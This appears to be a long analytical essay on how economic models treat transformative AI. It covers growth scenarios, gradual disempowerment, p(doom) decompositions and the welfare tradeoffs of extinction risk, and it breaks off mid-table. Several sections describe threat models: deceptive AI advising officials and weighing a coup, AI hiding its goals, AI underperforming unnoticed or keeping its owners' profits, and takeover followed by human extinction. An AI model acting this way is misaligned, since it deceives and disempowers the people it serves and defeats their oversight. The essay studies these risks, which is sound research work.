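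Other critics argue that the story confuses test results with economic usefulness. *AI 2027 media reactions criticism*, by AI Futures Project, describes one reviewer who expected AI to become a good coder long after it mastered coding benchmarks. AI Futures Project has since moved part of the way towards this view. Its newest forecasts rely less on the length of test tasks that AI can complete, and more on revenue and on how much AI speeds up real programming.

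AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds to people who expect slow adoption by predicting that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make today's arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. This is a good reply to the claim that AI will never manage a factory, but a weaker one to the point that factories take time to build, because that limit applies to a superintelligent manager too.

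### Why a takeover need not pass through GDP

The best defence of *AI 2027* is that very little of its takeover depends on the wider economy. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander separates bottlenecks that slow AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow automation, such as regulation and the time needed to build factories. The second group may hold back growth for decades without slowing research inside an AI company, which already has the chips and electricity that software research needs.

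In AI 2027, officials and executives vote in October 2027 on whether to keep using a deceptive AI system. The system is already better than any human at AI research, but unemployment is still within its normal range. In December, its successor advises senior officials and could plausibly attempt a coup. The factories that make a million robots a month come a year later. Someone who watched only the growth and employment figures would have had little warning before the vote.

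Hacking requires even less physical capital, because an AI system can copy itself onto computers that other people built. Persuasion requires access to the right people, and a system that advises ministers and generals could influence a war or an election without robots. In an interview for The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo said that if people kept AI under control, he could imagine most lives having changed little by 2030, with zones full of robot factories nearby.

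Capital matters more for what an AI system could do after gaining influence. In the story, the system decides against an open coup in 2027 because people could probably still switch it off. The killing starts only in 2030, when robots can keep the economy running. Alexander likewise writes that misaligned AI could act against people once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If robots took ten years longer to build, AI would depend on human miners, electricians and chip-factory workers for that much longer. That would give people more time to notice and resist, and would probably postpone extinction, but it might not prevent AI from gaining political control.

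Macroeconomic evidence can count against the stories' claims about the robot build-up, growth rates and the date at which AI could do without people. It has almost no bearing on whether AI can speed up research fiftyfold inside one company, break into well-defended computers, manipulate officials or hide its goals. Spending of $400 billion on data centres is about 0.4 percent of world output, and a decisive advance in software could happen without changing that figure. Evidence on AI's abilities has to come from experiments on AI systems, security tests and measurements of research inside the companies. Those measurements currently range from AI making programmers 4 percent faster to making them four times as fast.

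## What do the models leave out about misaligned AI?

The equations in economists' scenarios do not represent misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The scenarios assume that AI does the work people give it and that people own everything it produces. Misaligned AI could make both assumptions false.

The assumption of obedience enters where Korinek and Suh describe a single task. For every task that machines can do,

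y = k + ℓ

where y is the amount of the task that gets done, k is the capital a firm assigns to it, and ℓ is the labour. One unit of capital always yields one unit of the task. In the 2026 model of Korinek and colleagues, the productivity of capital varies, but firms still rent it and give each piece of work to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. A machine has a price and a productivity. It has no aims, and it can't cheat or bargain.

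The assumption about ownership enters through Korinek and Suh's equation for saving:

change in K = Y − C − δK

All output in the model is either consumed or spent on machines, including replacements for worn-out ones. A single household does all the consuming and owns all the machines, so extra output either makes people better off now or adds to what they own. Rising GDP therefore makes people richer by assumption. The household also always keeps its property, because the model includes nobody who could take it.

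These assumptions are much older than AI. Korinek (2018) pointed out in *Artificially Intelligent Agents* that standard economics treats humans as agents with preferences and machines as objects that absorb investment. That division works for tractors, but it suits AI less well if AI develops from tool to advisor to agent to autonomous actor, the path Korinek (2026) describes in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*.

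### When AI systems control some of the capital

Suppose machines do all the work and AI systems control 1 percent of the capital, which they use for their own goals. In Korinek and Suh's numbers, a unit of capital produces 0.5 a year and loses 0.1 to wear. People save 56 percent of output, so their capital would grow by 18 percent a year. If the AI systems reinvested everything, their capital would grow by 40 percent a year. The table ignores the small contribution of human labour.

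| Year | Output (start = 1) | Human consumption (start = 1) | Capital that AI systems control | Share of output that people consume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 44% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 8% | 40% |
| 20 | 66 | 37 | 45% | 24% |
| 30 | 1,847 | 221 | 88% | 5% |

If people controlled all the capital, output and human consumption in year 30 would both be 221 times their starting levels. If AI systems controlled some of the capital, GDP would be eight times higher than that, but people would be no better off. Judged by GDP alone, the second economy would look more successful.

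People in this example still become much richer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this relative disempowerment, meaning that people keep or increase their purchasing power but lose influence over what the economy does. Absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs, requires something that nobody can produce more of, such as land. If everyone spends the same fraction of income on land, people with 12 percent of all income can use 12 percent of the land. Landowners would gain as land prices rose, but everyone else would have to pay more. Energy could have a similar effect, because growing food takes a lot of it and Korinek expects wages to fall faster than energy prices.

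AI systems don't need legal ownership to control capital. In other slides, Korinek (2018) separates property rights from who actually decides where resources go. For example, a family trust might have an AI manager with instructions to maximise the fund's value for ever. The family would own the fund, but the manager would never pay anything out, because it would be following its instructions exactly.

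Legal ownership could also fail. Kulveit (2026) notes in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that a property right often amounts to a row in a database run by a state or company. The right is worth something only while the state is able and willing to enforce it. An economist who assumes secure property therefore also assumes something about who holds power.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, questions why AI systems would end up with capital at all. Competition may force people to let AI manage their money without supervision, but they can still own the profits. This argument holds if the AI hands over the profits when its owner asks, but a misaligned AI might not.

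### When AI's work is worse than it looks

Economists measure automation by how many tasks machines do. If machines do some of these tasks badly and nobody notices, measured automation stays the same while the economy produces less than it seems to.

If every machine in Korinek and Suh's worked example did only 80 percent of the work it appears to do, output at the starting point would be 8 percent lower than it seems. When machines do 80 percent of tasks, it would be 16 percent lower. After full automation, long-run growth would be 13 percent a year instead of 18, because each machine would yield less output to reinvest. Official GDP might not show the shortfall if buyers pay full price for poor work and statisticians can't judge its quality.

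A shortfall spread evenly across all tasks would be fairly harmless compared with one concentrated in a few critical tasks. An AI system might write excellent billing software but weak security checks. Output would look normal for years, until someone exploited the weakness.

Economists have studied related problems. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) summarises a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant machines" copy themselves faster than the others. If buyers can't reliably tell these from machines that work as intended, prices no longer direct resources to the right uses. This can happen without any machine planning it, because the mutants spread just by multiplying faster.

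Economists also have a large body of theory about employees and contractors whose aims differ from those of the people who hire them. Carroll showed in 2015 that an employer who doesn't know what a worker might do should offer a fixed share of whatever the worker earns for the firm. But *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* notes that this result assumes nothing the worker does can severely harm the employer. A salesperson on commission can usually do no worse than sell nothing, whereas an AI agent with access to a company's bank accounts and servers could destroy the company. The AI agent also might not be motivated by pay.

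### Losing bargaining power without a rebellion

People could lose influence even if every AI system does what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed, though it is nearly absent in some oil-rich states. Their governments get their money from oil rather than taxes, so they can be less responsive to their citizens.

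Korinek and Suh's model can show how much bargaining power workers would lose. At the start of their simulations, a strike by every worker would stop all production, because production requires tasks that machines can't do. In a fully automated economy with a capital stock of 9, the same strike would reduce output by 10 percent. After ten more years of growth at 18 percent a year, it would reduce output by less than 2 percent.

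Over those ten years, the cost of topping up wages to their starting level falls from 18 percent of output to about 3 percent, so compensating workers becomes easy to afford. During the same period, workers lose the power to demand that compensation.

Handing work to AI could also affect the use of force. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the families they come from risks a coup. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both restraints and to make protests easier to predict and prevent. Companies and governments would still have strong reasons to hand over more work, because those that insisted on human oversight would fall behind competitors that did not.

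AI might also change which ideas survive in a culture. In the past, an ideology that ruined the people who held it usually died out with them or lost to less harmful rivals. If AI systems can keep such an ideology alive and spread it, the harm it does to people would no longer limit it in this way. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this but argues that people with money would still decide which books, films and ideas sell.

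### Ownership, voting and redistribution

Economists usually reply first that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, since anyone can make more copies. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

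This protects the average person better than the typical one. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 percent own no shares. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in homes, which contribute nothing to building computers or robots. The share of US corporate capital in private companies, which small investors mostly can't buy into, has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to end up with whoever is richest when full automation arrives, or with the heirs who save and invest most. They see a global, steeply progressive tax on capital as essentially the only remedy, unless the rich become unusually generous.

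Owning most of the economy before AGI also doesn't guarantee owning most of it afterward. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares people after AGI to the landed aristocracy, which owned almost all capital before the Industrial Revolution. Land kept its value, but factories became a source of wealth that landowners did not automatically control. The comparison is imperfect, because investors today can buy shares in AI companies, while landowners would have struggled to foresee the rise of factories. But it does show that a class can lose its dominance without anyone confiscating its property.

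Voting could make up for unequal ownership, since a majority without capital can vote to tax the minority that has it. Governments would have to change how they raise money, because most of their revenue now comes from labour. Korinek proposes moving first to taxes on consumption and eventually to taxes on the accumulation of AI capital. A standard theorem in welfare economics suggests that such redistribution can work, because under ideal conditions society can reach any efficient outcome by first redistributing what people own and then leaving the rest to markets. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* objects that those who gain power from AI might use that power to prevent the redistribution.

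Kulveit and colleagues argue that even successful redistribution has a drawback. Governments now depend on citizens for revenue. If citizens instead depended on governments for most of their income, they would have to rely entirely on the state to keep serving them when it needed them less. A constitutional right to a share of AI profits would help only while courts and officials upheld it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. Only a few governments and companies lead in AI. If their systems are honest, the people in charge will learn that they are about to lose control, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The essay considers extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, about ten times as likely as all humans losing power even though AI is technically aligned.

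That argument seems strong when applied to presidents and chief executives, but not very reassuring for everyone else. For someone without capital, it makes little practical difference whether a few hundred people hold power or no one does, but preventing the loss would take different measures in each case. If a small group keeps control, the remedies are mostly political, such as taxes, competition law and limits on automated policing. If AI systems gradually stop serving even their owners, those remedies fail unless researchers also solve the technical problem.

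Kulveit and colleagues' case is weakest where they treat handing decisions to AI as a loss in itself. People who rely on a good doctor or lawyer give up some decisions and usually get more of what they want. The danger is that they can't replace an adviser who stops serving them.

### How misalignment could slow the economy

Because the scenarios leave out misalignment, they seem too optimistic about how people will fare, and they could also overestimate how fast the transition will happen. If AI agents delete a company's records or leak its customers' data, other companies will delay using them, insurers will charge more, and regulators may impose tests or pauses.

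If misaligned AI caused accidents or made people trust AI less, the main effect in the Anthropic Institute's model would be lower diffusion, the share of suitable work for which people actually use AI. Korinek and colleagues set diffusion as an input, at 60 percent in their extreme scenario, and don't connect it to accidents or trust.

Suppose AI is just as capable but distrust holds diffusion at the modest scenario's 20 percent. Instead of 0.144, the shortcut for the productivity gain then gives

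0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048

The productivity gain falls from about 15 percent to 5 percent. Office workers would probably keep more of their jobs and pay than in the extreme scenario, especially if companies hired people to check AI's output. A scenario that leaves out misalignment can therefore overstate both unemployment and growth.

A pause would also be costly once growth is fast. If an economy is growing by 18 percent a year, delaying that growth by one year leaves output about 16 percent lower at every later date than it would have been without the pause. The loss would be smaller if people kept building useful machines during the pause.

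Writers on gradual disempowerment also tend to overlook that a society visibly losing control of its institutions might well interrupt progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that their accounts combine a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted AI progress.

How much misalignment slows adoption depends on whether anyone notices it. Customers abandon an agent that makes obvious mistakes, but an agent that does excellent work while hiding its goals attracts more of them. The most dangerous kind of misalignment may therefore slow adoption least, and a few early, embarrassing accidents could be useful if they make people more careful. Competition also weakens the effect, because a company that withdraws its agents after an accident may lose business to rivals that keep theirs, unless regulators require every company to stop using them.

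GDP could turn out higher or lower than in the scenarios. AI systems that reinvest everything would make the economy grow faster than people would choose, while distrust and pauses would make it grow more slowly. No simple correction, such as reducing every growth forecast by a fifth, would account for both.

### When the omission is reasonable

Economists have a good defence for leaving out misaligned AI, since every model isolates a few forces, and one that included armies, elections and deceptive software would be too complicated for anyone to learn much from it about wages. In their 2026 paper, Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks and political economy, meaning the struggle over who sets the rules and who benefits, among the forces they leave out, and say that these could matter in any of their scenarios. Korinek also said in a lecture on transformative AI that he had little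 to say about alignment.

Economists can imagine alternatives. In slides from 2018, Korinek treats humans and machines symmetrically, as entities that absorb resources and supply work, and shows that an economy made up only of machines is feasible. In the lecture, he said that an economy could run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines", though he did not think people wanted that.

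Professional incentives may explain why such work is rare. An economist who commented on Kulveit's essay wrote that reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions, and that papers on transformative AI are much easier to publish if they make small changes to established models. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* suggests that economists like to study trade-offs and may find work on extreme outcomes, such as human extinction, hard to publish.

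Kulveit thinks most economic models of the world after AGI are irrelevant or misleading because they rest on too many unstated assumptions. He calculates that a conclusion that depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, holds in only 0.6 percent of cases. This exaggerates the problem, because the assumptions are not independent. If courts still work and AI obeys its owners, property is probably secure too, so several of the assumptions would tend to hold or fail together.

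Another reader, commenting on *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, asked which conclusions fail, and pointed out that predictions of explosive growth or a falling labour share don't seem to depend on whether AI systems are also consumers. That is largely right for results about production. If machines can do all the work and firms use them, labour becomes less scarce regardless of who owns the machines. Results about who benefits are much more fragile, because they depend directly on ownership and control.

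The defence therefore works well for questions that assume people control AI. A finance ministry can use the 2026 model to estimate how much revenue it would lose if the labour share fell to 45 percent, without needing a theory of AI deception. Even people who expect an AI takeover can use such results for the years before it, when AI still mostly does what people ask.

Readers can mistake a conditional result for an overall judgement about the future. Anthropic's companion piece describes society in its fastest scenarios as far wealthier and says the challenge is to share the gains. That follows from the model, and a disclaimer at the end mentions catastrophic risks, but someone who reads only the main text could conclude that distribution is the main problem left to solve. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi makes a similar criticism of Trammell and Patel, whose forecast of extreme inequality implicitly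 requires that humans remain the main owners of capital and that others respect their property indefinitely.

The omission can do the most harm in policy comparisons. Korinek and Suh calculate that an economy that holds back automation to protect wages eventually forgoes almost all the output it could have had. Their calculation counts the lost output in full but gives no value to the extra time people would have to find out whether the machines do what their owners want. A reader could easily miss this and take the result as an argument against slowing AI for any reason.

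## What changes when economists include an AI takeover?

When economists include an AI takeover in a model, the main question changes from how fast output can grow to how much risk of human extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. Their answers range from almost zero to almost 100 percent, depending mostly on how much they assume people would gain from becoming far richer than they are today.

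### Four steps to catastrophe

The most detailed treatment is by Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*. P(doom) is the informal name for the probability that AI kills everyone or permanently disempowers humanity. The paper breaks it into four steps:

- Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within some chosen period (probability p₁).
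- It takes over, meaning that AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer intervene (p₂).
- Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃).
- If its goals are good at first, they later turn out to be wrong and nobody can correct them (p₄).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Two paths lead to catastrophe, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1−p₃)p₄

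If each step has a probability of 0.5, the total is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19 percent. Three of the paper's examples show that very different beliefs can produce a similar total.

| | Every step at 0.5 | Takeover unlikely | Takeover likely, but AI probably aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Catastrophe | 18.75% | 19.5% | 15.2% |
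| Takeover by AI that stays aligned | 6.25% | 10.5% | 64.8% |
| Transformative AI without takeover | 25% | 70% | 20% |
| No transformative AI | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Growiec and Prettner list these examples next to public estimates of p(doom) by Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. They chose the values of the individual steps themselves as illustrations, so these values don't represent the views of those three people. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert who has estimated the four steps separately.

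### Why they tie explosive growth to a takeover

In this framework, people can get moderately faster growth from transformative AI while staying in charge, but not a growth explosion. Growiec and Prettner conclude that an explosion requires full automation of production or research, including the high-level decisions. If people still make those decisions in management, politics and the military, they become a bottleneck, because machines that work thousands of times faster have to wait for them.

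This is a stronger claim than most growth models make, since several of them produce explosive growth while people keep ownership and control. It seems too strong. In Korinek and Suh's model, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, people who kept 1 percent of all tasks would eventually limit output, but only at about 2,300 times its starting level. Reaching that limit would take roughly 25 years of growth at 30 percent a year. People could also let AI make decisions without losing the ability to overrule it.

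Growiec and Prettner argue that competition would also remove the human veto, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect, and that this change would be irreversible once AI was far ahead of people. This is a plausible reason to expect a takeover, but it is a claim about politics and competition and does not follow from the production function.

### One good outcome and five bad ones

In the good outcome, which they call "cornucopia", AI has exactly the goals a benevolent human planner would have, and people can correct it if those goals change. Nobody dies because of AI, and the economy grows as fast as computing power and robots accumulate. They estimate this rate at 20 to 30 percent a year, based on past progress in computing.

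The paper describes five ways for a takeover to go wrong:

- AI values something that has nothing to do with people, and takes the energy and materials they need to live.
- Its goal leaves out something essential, such as oxygen or fresh water. People survive until AI discovers how to produce what it values without the rest.
- Its goal counts something deadly as a benefit, such as a blissful new drug that people cannot stop taking.
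- Growth has side effects that slowly become lethal, and AI ignores them because it locked in its goals before anyone knew about them.
- AI stops working, perhaps because it finds a way to give itself unlimited reward, and people cannot run the factories it built.

Only the first case requires killing people immediately. In the other cases, people could live very well for decades before they died, so prosperity in the first few years after a takeover would be weak evidence that AI was aligned.

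### How much risk a planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two economies. In one, people stay in control, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year and AI cannot cause extinction. In the other, AI takes over and consumption grows by between 5 and 40 percent a year, but everyone may die, after which utility is zero. While people are alive, the planner values their consumption at

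u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1−θ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level and θ (theta) measures risk aversion. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C. The higher θ is, the less extra consumption is worth to someone who is already rich. Above 1, utility is bounded. At 1.5, for example, it can never exceed 2, however rich people become.

The planner also gives less weight to the future, at a discount rate between 0.2 and 5 percent a year. The table uses a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent a year after a takeover.

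| Risk aversion (θ) | If extinction is certain, earliest acceptable date | If extinction may come at takeover, highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | After 20 years | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | After 42 years | 45% |
| 1.5 | After 196 years | 0.28% |
| 2 | After 379 years | 0.001% |

They consider a risk aversion of 1.5 realistic and conclude that people should develop transformative AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. (One passage mistakenly gives 0.0028 percent.) At that level of risk aversion, the acceptable risk stays between 0.05 and 0.3 percent for every combination of growth and discount rates in the paper. With logarithmic utility, it ranges from 6 to 91 percent.

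The planner would also pay a lot to make a takeover safe. With logarithmic utility and the same growth and discount rates, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Consumption would fall to an eighth of its former level, but with the economy growing by 30 percent a year, it would recover in about seven years.

For the same reason, these figures are a poor guide to what governments should spend now, before such growth has arrived. The paper also makes a misleading comparison. Growiec and Prettner write that the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption even at the estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts p(doom) below 0.01 percent. But their calculation starts after a takeover and sets p₃ and p₄ at 0.01 each, a risk of about 2 percent, which is 200 times LeCun's estimate.

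### Why the curvature of utility decides the answer

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) found the same sharp divide in a simpler model. Judging by what people and governments pay to reduce the risk of death, a year of life in the United States is worth around $250,000, about six times average yearly consumption. In the model, this figure determines how much better life could get.

Suppose θ is 2 and today's consumption is 1. Utility is then

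u(c) = 7 − 1/c

where Jones chooses the 7 so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. Utility is 6 now and would be 7 with infinite consumption. Even a singularity could therefore add only the missing seventh of the best possible life. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide half of that gain anyway, given how the model discounts the future. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is therefore

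1/7 × 1/2 = 7.1 percent

With θ at 3, today's life falls only a thirteenth short of the best possible one. Ordinary growth would close two thirds of that gap, so the acceptable risk falls to 2.6 percent. With logarithmic utility (θ = 1), there is no best possible life, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason economists usually prefer values of θ above 1.

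The difference is just as large when growth is finite. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and brings a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, a planner with logarithmic utility would use it for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the chance of extinction would be one in three. A planner with θ at 2 would stop after four and a half years, when people were 57 percent richer and the total risk had reached 4 percent. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, neither planner would use AI at all.

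### A hidden assumption about the value of life

When the curvature parameter θ is 2, the acceptable risk in Jones's model is 4.9 percent in return for 10 percent growth, while in Growiec and Prettner's it is 0.001 percent in return for 30 percent growth. The subsistence level explains this gap, not curvature, which is the same in both cases.

Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they need for life to be better than death. This ratio is close to the number of dollars an average American consumes in a year, so the threshold appears to be about one dollar a year. With a threshold that low, people are already so close to the maximum possible utility that growth can hardly improve their lives. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or some $20 million, if θ is 1.5, and more than $2 billion if θ is 2.

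If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model, and the rest of Growiec and Prettner's calculation stays the same, the acceptable risk becomes 59 percent with logarithmic utility, 16 percent with θ at 1.5 and 8 percent with θ at 2. The acceptable risk still falls as risk aversion (θ) rises, but it no longer drops suddenly to almost zero. Leaders of AI companies have estimated p(doom) at about 10 to 25 percent. These estimates are at least 35 times the acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner's baseline, but with the more ordinary value of life they lie on both sides of the limit.

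### Longer lives as a reason to take the risk

AI that can raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year might also cure diseases. Jones supposes that it cuts the yearly risk of death from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. With θ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, the acceptable risk of extinction then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. The ceiling on utility doesn't limit the benefit of longer life, because longer life adds years instead of making each year richer. In this model, longer life increases the value of the future by a third, which by itself justifies a risk of 25 percent.

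Growiec and Prettner reply that AI could raise other dangers as well as lower them, and that extinction from other causes is far less likely than extinction from misaligned AI. The second part of the reply misses Jones's point, which is that the gain comes from preventing common causes of death, such as cancer and heart disease, rather than other kinds of extinction.

But the size of the gain depends on whose lives count. A risky cure can be a good bet for someone aged 60 who may otherwise die within 25 years. A planner who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would value the cure much less, because new generations replace people who die but nobody would replace humanity if it died out.

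### How much to spend on reducing the risk

So far the planner could only accept or refuse a fixed risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

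How much people should spend also depends on how much the money reduces the risk. In the baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction within ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of money could remove more than half. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent.

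Nobody knows these inputs, so Jones ran the model ten million times with different values. The best amount to spend averages 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs. It is at least 1 percent in about two thirds of them. In the remaining third, it is almost always zero because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. For example, the best amount is zero when the baseline risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

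These figures count only the lives of people already alive. They are also much better evidence of underspending on AI safety than a willingness to pay 87.5 percent of future consumption. One percent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has certainly grown since then, but it would have had to grow several thousandfold to reach that level. It is unclear whether researchers could use so much money well, and the model's numbers for this are guesses.

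### Whether slower growth is safer

Both of these approaches treat a world without advanced AI as safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) instead assumes that people already have dangerous technologies and could destroy themselves in any year. Long-run survival then depends on cumulative risk, the sum of the risks in all future years.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology with a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. If this takes 50 years, the chance of extinction along the way is 39 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the chance falls to 22 percent. If progress stops halfway, people face the same risk every year and will eventually go extinct.

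This assumes that a safer stage comes later, and the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised supporters of that claim for rarely defending it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a reason to expect a safer stage. As people become richer, they value another holiday or car less and staying alive more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk can then rise at first and fall later, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself. This works only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough, which is also what makes a planner refuse risky AI.

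Their result supports faster progress in general, but not necessarily in AI, because it requires safety measures to speed up along with dangerous technologies. In one of their examples, safety improves with time instead of with technology, and enough acceleration reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero. An AI race that leaves alignment research behind resembles this example more than it resembles balanced growth.

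It also matters whether danger comes from having a technology or from inventing it. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, a commenter objected that if growth stopped, risk might fall almost to zero because nobody would invent anything new and dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now treat this case separately. If each invention is like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, faster progress brings the pulls closer together without changing their number, so total risk stays the same. If running many dangerous experiments at once raises the risk more than proportionally, faster progress makes extinction more likely, according to a passage from the newer version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

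Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high. This conclusion is probably hardest to defend for a takeover by misaligned AI, because much of the danger comes from building a system more capable than any before it, and a single failure may be enough to cause a takeover.

### Risk without a takeover

In Growiec and Prettner's tree, AI cannot cause extinction unless it takes over. They acknowledge that accidents and misuse would add to the total risk of extinction. Jones gives the example of people using AI to design a virus ten times as deadly and contagious as smallpox, which requires no takeover.

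Including such risks raises p(doom), but it can also make a takeover more attractive. For example, if an economy controlled by people has a 1 percent chance of extinction from engineered viruses, and aligned AI in control would prevent it, the acceptable risk from a takeover rises from 0.28 percent to about 1.3 percent with θ at 1.5. If the viruses are equally dangerous whether people or AI are in control, the acceptable risk does not change.

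### When policy changes the odds

The formula for p(doom) is correct as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. But when the formula is used to judge a policy, one decision can change several of the probabilities. Suppose every probability starts at 0.5 and better safety research halves p₃ and p₄. P(doom) falls from 19 to 11 percent. If people then trust AI more and hand over more decisions to it, p₂ might rise to 0.8, which would bring p(doom) back up to 17.5 percent.

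The speed of development matters too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, better AI and safety research. The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that developing AI at full speed for 18 months carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under one alternative, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops AI at the original pace but up to a year later. By then it has much more computing power, so development needs a smaller share and the rest can be spent on safety research.

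The risk falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. These results depend on safety research being productive enough, and nobody has measured whether it is. But they show that p₃ can depend on policy, and that the best option may be something other than risky AI or no AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post that adds pauses to Jones's model, reaches a similar conclusion. After its author corrected a coding error in August 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

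### Survival without control

The welfare comparison assumes that misaligned AI kills everyone and that aligned AI is perfect. If misaligned AI instead took control permanently but left people alive with today's standard of living, the planner, with θ at 1.5, would accept a 73 percent chance of this outcome in return for a 27 percent chance of cornucopia. The utility function counts only consumption, so losing control over their future does not reduce people's welfare in the model. The paper describes permanent disempowerment as a form of doom, but its welfare calculation can represent that only by giving such a life no value.

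Perfect alignment is also harder to define than the tree suggests. Growiec and Prettner note that AI might try to maximise total happiness, average happiness or the happiness of the worst-off person. Maximising total happiness could lead to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Maximising average happiness could lead AI to keep the population small, even by killing people. Many people would call either outcome misaligned, although each follows from a theory of welfare that some philosophers defend.

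### Whose attitude to risk counts

Economists estimate risk aversion from how individuals save, work and insure themselves, and then use the same number for humanity. Jones points out that the model therefore treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. Many people would consider extinction much worse, because if only 10 percent died, the survivors could rebuild and have children.

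Growiec and Prettner agree that people may accept more risk to themselves than to humanity. They suggest using a higher discount rate to represent the extra weight on extinction. This is doubtful, because in their results a higher discount rate makes later extinction more acceptable. With θ at 1.5, raising the rate from 3 to 5 percent moves the earliest acceptable date for extinction from 196 to 118 years after a takeover. A separate penalty for extinction would represent the concern more directly, but economists have no market or survey from which they could easily estimate its size.

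The planner is imaginary. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the real decision, and they think these people are unusually willing to take risks and under pressure from rivals. They suggest representing this group roughly with a θ of 1 or below. With the paper's baseline growth and discount rates, such a decision-maker would go ahead even if the chance of immediate extinction were 45 percent.

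## How could anyone tell which scenario is under way?

For the next year or so, the usual economic statistics probably won't show which scenario is under way. All three of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios start from the same position in mid-2026, with AI able to affect 14 percent of human tasks and people using it for 10 percent of the instances of those tasks. Almost all the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues point out that data showing little change are equally consistent with a future in which AI's effects stay small and with the first months of one in which AI transforms the economy.

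The scenarios diverge in AI use before they diverge in economic output. In the model, capability and use both follow S-shaped curves from 2026 to 2030. The formula for those curves gives these values for the end of 2027. The last row comes from the shortcut for productivity.

| | Mid-2026 | End of 2027, modest | End of 2027, substantial | End of 2027, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tasks that AI can affect | 14% | 16% | 20% | 29% |
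| Diffusion (share of instances in which people use it) | 10% | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| Share of all human tasks performed with AI | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
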